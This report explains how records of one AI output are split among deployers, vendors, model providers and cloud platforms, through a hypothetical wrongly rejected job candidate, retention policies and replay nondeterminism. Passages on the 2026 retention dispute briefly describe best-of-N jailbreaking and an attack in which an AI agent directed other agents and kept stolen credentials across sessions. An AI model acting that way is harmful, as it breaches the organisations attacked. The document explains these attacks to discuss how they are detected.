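# Who keeps the records of an AI system's decisions: model providers, deployers and the reconstruction of harmful outputs

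## The companies behind one AI output and the records it leaves

Many organisations that use a large AI model do not run it themselves. Their software sends a request over the internet, through an API (application programming interface), to a company that does. It then displays or acts on the output it receives, which is usually text. The company that runs the model and sells access to it is the model provider. The organisation that uses the finished system under its own authority, such as a bank, a hospital or an employer, is the deployer. Often a software vendor buys access from the model provider and sells a product to the deployer.

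When an AI output harms someone, investigators will want to know what the system received, what it produced and what people then did. Their material is the decision record, which is everything anyone stored about that output, including the input, the instructions, any retrieved documents, the model version and settings, tool calls, filter results, the output itself and the human follow-up. This record is rarely stored in one place, because each company can keep only what passes through its own systems, and those systems handle different parts of the exchange.

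### A wrongly rejected candidate

In a hypothetical case, an employer in the EU screens CVs with a vendor's product. The vendor has no language model of its own, so for each CV its software builds a request, sends it to a model provider's API and turns the reply into a score and a recommendation. On day 0 the product marks a candidate as unsuitable on the grounds that she lacks a professional licence, and the employer rejects her. She in fact holds the licence, and her CV mentions it. She complains on day 45, and an authority asks for the records on day 200.

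Several things could have gone wrong. The vendor's software may have lost a page while converting the file to text, or retrieved last year's job description. The employer may have entered the wrong licence in its hiring criteria. The model provider may have added an instruction that altered the result, or the model may have misinterpreted the CV. Any traces of these faults would be held by different companies, which keep records for different lengths of time.

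The EU AI Act classifies this use of AI as high-risk. Its Annex III lists the analysis and filtering of job applications, including CV screening, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), human involvement does not affect the classification under the European Commission's guidelines, so the product remains high-risk even if a recruiter checks every recommendation.

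### Three roles, sometimes in one company

The AI Act calls two of the three companies providers. Under *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name or trademark. The company with the model is therefore the provider of a model and the vendor is the provider of a system, so it helps to call the vendor the system provider. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change either definition.

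Other documents use different terms, and "developer" does not always mean the same company. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, a "developer" is a customer of the API, which in the CV case is the vendor. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, the "developer" is the upstream company that designs the model.

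One company can hold more than one role. An employer that builds its own CV-sifting agent on a model API becomes a system provider as well as a deployer, and Data Protection Report adds that the same happens to a company that puts its brand on another company's high-risk system. The legal tests for this are complicated, and they decide who must log what. NTIA similarly notes that a deployer that fine-tunes a model, or trains it further for its own purpose, also acts as a developer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI as an example of a research lab that is also a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. If a model provider sold its own CV-screening product, the vendor's records and the model provider's records would belong to one company, which would remove a good part of the evidence problem.

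Other companies can also be involved. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes cloud platforms, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, that offer other firms' models alongside their own. It also describes vendors that repackage an AI service under another name, such as sellers of exam-proctoring software for universities that ran on Amazon's facial recognition and copywriting software that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. A vendor that buys model access through a cloud platform sends its requests to the platform, and whether the model's developer receives them depends on the arrangement between the developer and the platform. Which models remain available can also depend on the seller. Anthropic's documentation page *Tool use with Claude* lists Claude Opus 4.1 as retired except on Bedrock (Amazon's platform) and Google Cloud.

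Starting from 36 model providers, Cen and colleagues ran automated searches over more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. They found relationships among about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after dropping those that appeared only rarely. They warn that public documents omit private deals. An authority could not count on such documents to identify the model one employer's screening product used on day 0, and would have to ask the vendor.

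### The path of one request

The request begins when the candidate uploads a CV to the employer's careers page. The employer's system passes the file to the vendor, whose software extracts the text. The employer and the vendor can both keep the original file. The model provider receives only the extracted text, so if the extraction dropped a page, the provider's log would contain a shorter CV with no sign that a page was missing.

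The vendor's software surrounds that text with its own instructions, commonly called the system prompt, which include the task, the scoring scale and the employer's criteria. The employer sees the settings page where it typed the criteria, but usually not the prompt that the software builds from them. The model provider receives all of it as a list of labelled messages. In OpenAI's format, the vendor's instructions are labelled "developer", and the CV would probably be labelled "user", a catch-all for data that the application supplies. OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages. The application sets the labels on what it sends, and it may include messages labelled as the model's earlier replies that the model never generated. A model provider's log of a request is therefore good evidence of what the vendor sent, but weaker evidence of what happened earlier in the conversation.

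Many products also search a store of documents and paste the relevant passages into the request. Here the store might hold the job description and the employer's hiring guidelines. The vendor can record the search and which passages it returned or left out, while the model provider can record only the passages it received. The employer has the source documents, though by day 200 they may be later versions.

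The model provider may add text to the request. OpenAI states that it may insert system messages to steer the model, and that developers may not know that these messages exist or what they contain. Anthropic's API adds a special system prompt whenever a request offers the model tools; for Claude Opus 5.5 it is normally 286 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The vendor's copy of its own request is then not the full text that the model received. *Position is Power* (2025), a paper on system prompts as a source of bias, argues that each organisation in the chain can see only its own contributions to the prompt. That seems too strong for an ordinary API, since the vendor's prompt has to reach the model provider's servers to have any effect. But the vendor may not see what the model provider adds, and the employer typically sees neither the vendor's prompt nor the provider's additions.

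The model provider may also filter the text going in and coming out. It can record which filter acted and why, while the vendor may see only a refusal or an error. Some of OpenAI's models also generate a hidden chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes the answer. OpenAI shows developers at most a summary of it, partly because it may contain content that breaks the company's own policies and partly for competitive reasons. If the model wrote "no licence found on the CV" there, only the model provider could have kept that sentence.

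Before it answers, the model may call a tool, which is a program that does something the model cannot do by itself. Suppose the vendor lets it check names against a public register of licence holders. The model generates a structured call with the tool's name and the candidate's details, and the vendor's code runs the lookup. A second request then carries the result back to the model with an identifier that ties it to the call, so one CV produces two requests. The model provider can store the call and the result, but not what happened in between, such as the register being down and the vendor's code returning an empty answer. Anthropic calls a tool that runs in the vendor's code a client tool. With a server tool, such as its web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own infrastructure and the vendor receives the results, so it is the vendor that cannot record what happened in between.

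Finally, the output returns to the vendor, whose software may process it further. If the model gives the candidate 58 out of 100 and the vendor's software, on the employer's settings, marks everyone below 60 as unsuitable, the model provider's log would contain the score but no rejection. The employer sees a label and perhaps a sentence of explanation, and either a recruiter confirms the result or a rule sends the rejection letter automatically. OpenAI notes that in API applications the model cannot determine whether a separate end user exists or what that person does with the output. The model provider's logs will also lack this information unless the vendor happened to include it in the prompt.

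If the vendor hosts its own product and calls the model provider directly, the records divide roughly as follows. "Can store" means that the item passes through the company's own systems. "Sees" means that the company's staff can view the item, or some part or effect of it, but another company holds the full record.

| Record | Employer (deployer) | Vendor (system provider) | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
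| Original CV file | Can store | Can store | Cannot see |
| CV text sent to the model | Cannot see | Can store | Can store |
| Employer's hiring criteria | Can store | Can store | Can store, within the prompt |
| Vendor's system prompt | Cannot see | Can store | Can store |
| Document search, including rejected passages | Cannot see | Can store | Cannot see |
| Passages placed in the request | Cannot see which | Can store | Can store |
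| Text added by the model provider | Cannot see | Usually cannot see | Can store |
| Model provider's filter results | Cannot see | Sees the effect, e.g. a refusal | Can store |
| Hidden chain of thought | Cannot see | Sees a summary at most | Can store |
| Model version and settings | Cannot see | Can store what it requested | Can store what it ran |
| Call to the licence register and the result returned | Cannot see | Can store | Can store |
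| How the register lookup ran | Cannot see | Can store | Cannot see |
| Model's full output | Sees what the product displays | Can store | Can store |
| Score after the cut-off | Sees | Can store | Cannot see |
| Recruiter's decision and reasons | Can store | Sees what the recruiter enters in the product | Cannot see |

The vendor can assemble the most complete record, though it lacks the model provider's additions and the recruiter's reasons. The employer, to whom the candidate will complain, can store the least about how the system reached its result. Some of these entries will vary by contract and product. For example, a vendor could let the employer export every prompt.

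### Why no company sees the whole chain

Cobbe and colleagues described this situation in general terms before most of today's products existed. Earlier writers on computers and responsibility had worried about the "many hands" inside one organisation. Cobbe and colleagues argued that the hands now belong to separate organisations, linked by data flows in what they call an algorithmic supply chain, and that each organisation has an "accountability horizon", a point beyond which it cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but may know nothing of the links after that. The employer knows its vendor and may know the name of the model provider, but it is less likely to know that the vendor sends scanned CVs to another firm for text recognition.

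They observe that the chain can differ from one request to the next, because the result of one service may determine which service the software calls next. The full chain may therefore be clear only after the output exists, so a list of suppliers in a contract cannot replace a log of the particular case. They also note that companies that do not know who they will have to answer to may not know what information to keep, or in what form. The vendor is in that position on day 0, when it has to decide what to log without knowing that this candidate will complain. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often these problems defeat an investigation.

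Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, extend the argument to components such as system prompts, filters, retrieval, tools and stored user preferences. They use the term "cascade" to describe how each component's output changes the next one's input, so that effects can add up, cancel out or produce something that no component would have produced alone. Their example is a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they are feeling overwhelmed, and a company database supplies their recent messages about deadlines and late-night work. An outside AI service analyses the material and classifies it as a mental-health crisis. The company's server then passes a crisis plan and the context to an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), which writes a therapeutic reply. The result is a high-priority case with a formal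 report on file, although the employee had only mentioned a stressful moment.

Although this case is invented, it shows why separate logs can mislead. The database returned real messages, and the language model wrote a suitable reply to the crisis that the request described. Even the classification might look defensible to someone who saw only the text that the service received. The escalation becomes visible when someone reads the steps in sequence, but Neumann and Singh argue that typically no entity can do so, since each sees and controls only the components that it manages. They write about audits of AI systems rather than investigations of single outputs, but the same reasoning applies. A company that ran the model, the product and the hiring itself would be an exception, since it could see nearly everything.

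Neumann and Singh think open models would help only in part, because access to a model's parameters reveals nothing about the software around it. In the CV case, who runs the model matters more. A vendor that ran an open-weight model on its own servers could store the filter results and the chain of thought itself. If it used the same model through another company's API, it would have the same gaps in its records as before.

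NTIA wanted model developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to report back on changes and actual effects. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason why knowledge of risks stays within each company. EU law now addresses part of this by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier. But the paper also points out that some risks arise from the interaction of several companies' technologies and appear only once the system is in use, so no company has that knowledge to share. In the candidate's case, someone would have to compare the vendor's log with the model provider's, which is possible on day 200 only if both still exist.

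## What each company stores and for how long

By day 200 the model provider has probably deleted its copy of the candidate's request. Model providers keep API traffic mainly to catch customers who misuse their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic usually delete it after about 30 days. Providers keep data from some features for longer, and some customers have arrangements under which the provider keeps almost nothing. The API account holder makes these choices. In the CV case that is the vendor, so the employer may not know which settings applied on day 0.

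### OpenAI's two kinds of stored data

OpenAI stores API data as abuse monitoring logs and as application state. The logs help it enforce its usage policies. They may contain prompts, responses and metadata such as the output of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories like harmless or suspicious). Application state is data that a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file or the earlier turns of a conversation.

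By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but could delete them sooner. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. OpenAI's description of the logs does not mention the hidden chain of thought, so even on day 5 an investigator could not assume that the logs would contain a sentence like "no licence found on the CV".

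How long OpenAI keeps application state depends on the endpoint, the address within the API that handles one type of request. The vendor could screen the same CV through any of several endpoints. Chat Completions normally leaves no application state. The Responses API keeps response data for at least 30 days unless the vendor turns storage off. OpenAI keeps conversations from the Conversations API, and the application state of requests submitted in batches, until someone deletes them. Two products that look identical to the employer could therefore leave very different records on day 200.

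With OpenAI's approval, customers can use either of two arrangements that reduce what it keeps. Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes customer content from the abuse monitoring logs but does not affect application state, so OpenAI still keeps stored responses for 30 days. Zero data retention (ZDR) excludes the same content from the logs and also disables storage for Chat Completions and the Responses API, even if the vendor's software is set to use it.

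OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. The Conversations, Files and Batches endpoints are not eligible and still store application state for ZDR customers. Under every arrangement, OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspect images for manual review. Prompt caching, which avoids processing the same text twice, may leave encrypted intermediate data on a machine for up to 24 hours, though this data would be of little use to an investigator. If the model calls a tool on another company's server, that company's retention rules apply to the data it receives.

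OpenAI may also withdraw both arrangements from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. Under what it calls Private Retention, it may then keep all of the customer's content in encrypted logs that its staff do not review unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which applies where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. A vendor's ZDR agreement is therefore weak evidence of what happened to a particular request, unless someone also checks the model and the endpoint.

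OpenAI will store a project's content in Europe only for customers that have ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring, Private Retention or Safety Retention, which gives European vendors a particular reason to have one of these arrangements. A vendor that wants its candidates' data to stay in Europe may well choose ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring, in which case OpenAI does not keep the ordinary 30-day log of prompts and responses.

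### Anthropic's 30 days and the Covered Models

Anthropic's default is harder to establish because its own pages conflict. *API and data retention* says the company does not keep prompts and outputs by default, except with its most capable models. But *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* calls 30 days the standard setting and refers to organisations that already have it. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a rule requiring 30 days' retention for its strongest models. The rule changed nothing for API customers without ZDR, which makes sense only if Anthropic was already keeping their data. Thirty days is probably the default for an ordinary account, but a vendor would do well to check its own account's setting.

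Under ZDR, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses once it has returned the answer. As at OpenAI, some features are not covered. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. ZDR customers can still use these features through the API, so a developer at the vendor could move CV screening to batches to save money and, perhaps without noticing, create a record that the company's contract seems to rule out.

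ZDR doesn't cover text that Anthropic's automated safety systems flag, which the company may keep for up to two years. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers, so it may know that a classifier found nothing suspicious in a request whose text no longer exists. That would help very little in the case of the wrongly rejected candidate, because these classifiers are designed to detect misuse rather than errors.

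Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its strongest models, which it calls Covered Models, for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires it to keep them. This stricter rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and applies to models so capable that their misuse would create higher risks. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from 9 June, versions 5.1 of both from 31 August, and versions 5.2 from 9 November. Any commercial customer can use the Fable models, but only approved partners can use the Mythos models.

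Claude Opus 5.5 is not on the list, so a vendor with ZDR can use it without its text being retained. If the same vendor calls Fable, the API returns an error until an administrator turns on 30-day retention for a workspace, a subdivision of the vendor's account. The change applies only to later requests. If a vendor switched models during a recruitment round, Anthropic could therefore keep records for 30 days for some candidates and have none for the others.

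According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, automated systems assess the retained data, and no employee can read it by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after it is flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

### Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft

If the vendor buys access through a cloud platform, the platform may hold the logs instead of the model's developer. On Bedrock, Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers choose among four settings that AWS's *Data retention* describes:

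| Bedrock mode | What happens to prompts and outputs |
|---|---|
| `none` | AWS writes nothing to durable storage and shares nothing with the model's developer |
| `default` | The model's own policy applies; AWS may keep data for safety purposes, but the developer does not receive it |
| `provider_data_share` | AWS may keep the data and share it with the developer, if the model requires this |
| `inherit` | The setting at the next level up applies: first the project, then the account, then the model's default |

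These modes set what the customer permits. Each model has its own list of acceptable modes, and AWS blocks a request if the customer's mode is not on that list. A vendor that sets a whole project to `provider_data_share` therefore does not send all its traffic to model developers. In AWS's example, data from Claude Opus 4.8 stays with AWS under that setting, while data from Claude Fable 5 goes to Anthropic.

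Because retention rules differ by model, the record of a single task can be split. Suppose a safety classifier declines a Fable 5 request and the vendor's software retries it with Opus 4.8. Under Opus 4.8's rules, AWS neither keeps the response nor passes it to Anthropic. Anthropic could then have a copy of the declined request but not of the answer the vendor used.

A vendor can use the `store` parameter to ask Bedrock's Responses API not to save a response, but for some models AWS may still keep the data for safety review, in a form that the customer cannot retrieve. The vendor might then tell an authority in good faith that no copy exists when AWS still has one. Only the `none` mode guarantees that no copy is kept.

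AWS and Anthropic also disagree about where Fable data goes. AWS says it shares prompts and outputs from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with Anthropic, which keeps them for up to 30 days. Anthropic says data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS. The AWS page names only the two models from June, so the arrangement may have changed since. An authority looking for such a record would have to ask both companies.

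On Google Cloud, data handling depends on which of two versions of Claude the customer uses. Anthropic handles the data in the version it manages, under the same rules as its own API. In the version Google manages, retained data stays in Google's environment under Google's rules. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic handles the data even though the customer buys through Microsoft, and customers set retention separately for each Azure subscription.

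### The 2026 dispute over zero data retention

Until June 2026, a bank with ZDR could use Anthropic's best generally available model without leaving its prompts on anyone else's servers. The Covered Models rule ended that, which Anthropic justified by arguing that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Each variation may look like a single failed attempt unless the earlier ones have been kept for comparison.

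Stolen company login details pose a similar problem, because each of the thief's requests comes from a legitimate account. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. These cases show that checking requests one at a time can miss serious attacks. They don't establish how many attacks a 30-day store would catch, or whether the model provider has to be the one that keeps it.

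In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. The resistance came from customers with their own confidentiality duties. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the new models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them.

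Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out several of these objections. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may have to notify all its own customers and amend their contracts. Some rules also restrict who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so an outside reviewer would be a problem even if the storage were perfectly secure. Willing's further claim that storing proprietary data violates the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, is too sweeping, because the GDPR limits the storage of personal data but does not ban it. The confidentiality objection doesn't depend on that claim.

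OpenAI answered on 19 August with a preview of Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the customer stores prompts and responses on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems then analyse related interactions together. An OpenAI executive gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in a later one. If the systems find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that appeals can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text.

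The preview also described a second version, in which OpenAI stores the content and the customer controls the encryption keys. OpenAI said its staff have no copy of those keys and so cannot read the text. The option that OpenAI now documents as Private Retention with Private Safety Processing rules out human review "unless required by applicable law". If that exception has any practical effect, there must be some way to decrypt the text, perhaps with the customer's help. Such a method would matter to an authority that wanted the candidate's record.

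OpenAI planned to start the roll-out in September. Its documentation now lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing as available and refers customers to a set-up guide, so the scheme appears to have moved beyond the preview. Customers still need OpenAI's approval for ZDR and must set up the storage themselves.

Anthropic announced its own scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. The customer can keep the data in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and sends flags to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

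EFS entered public beta on 24 November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). It works with Anthropic's own platform, including the version on AWS, and with Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry is planned. The cloud company runs the safeguards on Bedrock and in the Google-managed version. Each flag produces what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can open. Pogorelec notes that it contains no prompts or responses, so anyone investigating a flag has to find the text in the customer's storage.

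| | Private Safety Processing with ZDR (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the text | The customer | The customer, if it opts for its own storage |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it opts for its own keys |
| Who receives an alert | The customer in full; OpenAI learns the category and severity | The customer |
| Can the model provider's staff read the text? | Only if the customer shares it | No, with fully automated review |
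| Status in early December 2026 | Available to approved customers | Public beta, not yet on Microsoft Foundry |

Thirty days remains the default retention period for Covered Models, although some reports described Anthropic's change as the end of its retention rule. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June policy still applies to subscribers who are not enterprise customers. Anthropic offered eligible companies ZDR on the Fable models until they could move to EFS, but only for internal business applications. An employer that built its own CV screener might qualify, but a vendor that sells one to employers would need separate terms, which Anthropic says it has agreed for certain products.

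Under both schemes, customers must trust that software can read text but the people who run the software cannot. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses technologies that could support such a promise, including confidential computing, which isolates data from a machine's operator during processing, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software a machine is running. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. A design that keeps the provider's engineers from seeing the text also makes incidents harder to investigate, because the engineers have less to examine.

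The two schemes mainly change where evidence is stored. Ordinary ZDR leaves no text with the model provider, and unless the customer keeps its own log, no text anywhere. Under EFS, according to The Stack, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but in their own cloud and under their own retention policies. The vendor could then have a copy of the candidate's request on day 200 that it would not have had under ordinary ZDR. But the announcements don't require it to keep the copy that long, and a vendor that wanted to save on storage might keep only what the monitoring needs.

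In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia warned against treating Private Safety Processing as a forensic record, and noted that OpenAI does not present it as one. In his view, zero data retention (ZDR) shifts the burden of investigation to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now also has to provide staff to handle the alerts.

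### What the vendor and the employer keep

By default, a company that uses a model through an API has only the records that its own software stores. The API returns each answer once, so if the vendor's software reads the score and discards the rest, the vendor has only the score. The employer has only what the vendor's product passes on and what the employer's own recruitment system saves.

The vendor can switch on several tools to keep more. The easiest at OpenAI are stored responses and the Conversations API, but both leave the record on OpenAI's servers, and stored responses may disappear after 30 days. Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI forces response storage off, and ZDR doesn't cover data the vendor keeps through the Conversations API.

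Anthropic offers an export in the OpenTelemetry format, a widely used standard for recording what software does. It sends a record of each step to a service that the vendor chooses, and that service's retention rules apply. Anthropic allows this export under zero data retention (ZDR) if the feature that produced the data is eligible for ZDR, so a vendor can keep its own log for years while the model provider keeps nothing. The export is still in beta, and organisations on Anthropic's arrangement for US health data can export only metadata.

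Anthropic may keep records from its own apps for longer than records of API use. Its Compliance API gives organisations access to records of how their staff use Claude, and by default Anthropic stores transcripts of local sessions in its Cowork and Claude Code apps for six years. If a recruiter had pasted the CV into Cowork instead of using the vendor's product, the transcript might easily outlast the dispute. Organisations can set a shorter period, and the Compliance API does not capture local sessions under zero data retention (ZDR).

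None of these tools can recover records from before it was switched on. They can preserve only the text sent to the model and the text it returned, so the record will lack the recruiter's reasons and what the vendor's software did before and after the call, unless the vendor or the employer records those separately. The employer has no account with the model provider, so it has to ask the vendor to switch on the API tools, ideally before it screens its first candidate.

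### The candidate's records on days 30, 45 and 200

The table shows which records of the model's input and output would still exist if the vendor had sent ordinary requests directly to the model provider and no safety system had flagged them. It then shows the records that the vendor and the employer make themselves.

| Record | Day 30 | Day 45 | Day 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's abuse monitoring log, default settings | At its limit | Gone | Gone |
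| OpenAI's stored response, if the vendor used the Responses API with default settings | Exists | Probably gone | Probably gone |
| OpenAI's stored conversation, if the vendor used the Conversations API | Exists until someone deletes it | Exists until someone deletes it | Exists until someone deletes it |
| OpenAI's copy under ZDR, eligible endpoints | No text | No text | No text |
| Anthropic's copy, 30-day retention | At its limit | Gone | Gone |
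| Anthropic's copy under ZDR, eligible features | No text | No text | No text |
| Copy in the vendor's cloud under EFS or Private Safety Processing | Depends on the vendor's policy | Depends on the vendor's policy | Depends on the vendor's policy |
| Vendor's own logs | Depends on the vendor's policy | Depends on the vendor's policy | Depends on the vendor's policy |
| Employer's file on the candidate | Depends on the employer's policy | Depends on the employer's policy | Depends on the employer's policy |

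With either default settings or ZDR, the model provider's copy is normally gone by the time the candidate complains. Under ZDR there is no such copy from the first day, and under default settings it is normally deleted around day 30, two weeks before she writes her letter. If she had complained on day 20, a vendor on default settings could have fetched the stored response from OpenAI and saved it, or asked the model provider to preserve its log, but a vendor with ZDR could have done neither.

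A safety flag or a court order could make the model provider keep its copy for longer. Anthropic might keep the text for two years if its safety systems had flagged the request, but those systems look for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a request to assess a CV is unlikely to trigger them. OpenAI says that, among API customers, the New York Times's demand for data preservation in its lawsuit against the company affected only those without ZDR. Neither a flag nor an order helps a candidate who complains after the text has been deleted on the normal schedule.

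On day 200, then, the authority will normally depend on the vendor's logs and the employer's file. The EU AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which would end around day 183, so a vendor could follow the Act and still have deleted its logs about two weeks before the authority's request.

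## What it takes to reconstruct, replay and explain an output

If the vendor kept its log, the authority has the complete text of the request about the candidate and of the model's answer on day 200. It could try to reconstruct the case, which means establishing what the system received, did and produced on day 0. It could try to replay the request, which means running it again to see whether it gives the same result. Or it could try to explain the result, which means finding out why the model's answer described her as unsuitable.

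A good log is enough to reconstruct an output. Replaying the output also requires the same model, settings and context, and the model provider controls several of these. Explaining it requires running experiments or examining the model's internals, and a log is not enough for either.

The candidate may still need only reconstruction. If the stored request lacks the page with her licence, the vendor's file conversion lost it, and nobody has to run the model again. Rerunning the model is also unnecessary if the employer's criteria name the wrong licence. Replay and explanation matter if the request contained the right criteria and the licence, but the model still answered that she had none.

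### The minimum record for each task

An approximate replay shows how the system usually answers such a request, while an exact replay must reproduce the original answer token by token. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists five technical facts, apart from the sampling settings, that a provider must record for an exact replay. The third row of the table includes these five facts.

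| Task | Minimum record |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The full request and answer, with the time, the model version and an identifier that ties them to the candidate; document searches, tool calls and filter results; what the product and the recruiter did with the answer |
| Approximate replay | All the inputs above, plus the sampling settings and any text the model provider added; the same model version must still be available |
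| Exact replay | All of that, plus the random seed, the exact model weights, the type of chip, the software versions, the way the provider divided the model among chips, and the number of requests it processed together at each step |
| Explanation | A working replay in which investigators can vary the input, or access to the model's internals; the recruiter's own reasons |

An approximate replay can be informative. Suppose investigators send the candidate's request 100 times and get 97 answers that she is unsuitable. Then the original answer was typical of the system, whatever caused it. If they get only 3, she was probably unlucky, and an employer that screened thousands of people is likely to have had other unlucky candidates. Neither result proves what the system did on day 0, so a replay cannot substitute for a missing log.

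### Why identical requests can get different answers

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each position it scores every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At an ordinary temperature, the same CV might get 58 out of 100 in one run and 61 in the next. If the vendor's cut-off is 60, only the first run would lead to a rejection. To repeat the draw, an investigator needs the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices.

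Hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of choosing by chance. The scores vary slightly because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. If a machine kept only three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right would give 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,010.

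The order varies because providers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies this as the main reason nearly all hosted models give inconsistent answers at temperature zero. The same request can get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. This usually doesn't affect the answer, but when two tokens almost tie, it can change which one scores higher. Since each token depends on the ones before it, the rest of the answer may then change too.

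To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". A single replay would have matched a stored answer less than 8% of the time, even if the stored answer had been the most common one.

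The experiment used one prompt and one model, so 80 versions per 1,000 is not a general rate. A CV screener's answer may also be much shorter, with fewer chances for a near-tie. But the score takes up only a token or two, and a near-tie there could decide the outcome for a candidate close to the cut-off.

Thinking Machines then replaced the routines that do the additions with versions that keep the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This made the system slower. A separate test used a smaller model on one GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models. Producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. Improving one component cut that to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the standard software. Cankaya puts the loss at about 20%, but the article gives that figure for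 matrix multiplication alone.

The computing overhead may be falling. Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise its code, and according to Cankaya, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for similar routines in its V4 models. But the vendor cannot install such routines through an API, so it depends on the model provider to offer them.

As a less demanding alternative, Cankaya proposes leaving the software unchanged and recording the batch size. Repeated runs with the same type of chip, software, number format, batch size and division of work matched bit for bit, except with certain routines for compressed models, where the order of additions depends on which part of the chip finishes first. The text of the other requests in a batch never affected the result, so a provider could log one extra whole number per step without keeping anyone else's data.

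An investigator may not need identical hardware either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip. It handles a small model, Qwen3 4B, but does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Most of the strongest models use this design. The investigator would also need the exact weights, which providers of closed models do not normally share.

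### What may have changed by day 200

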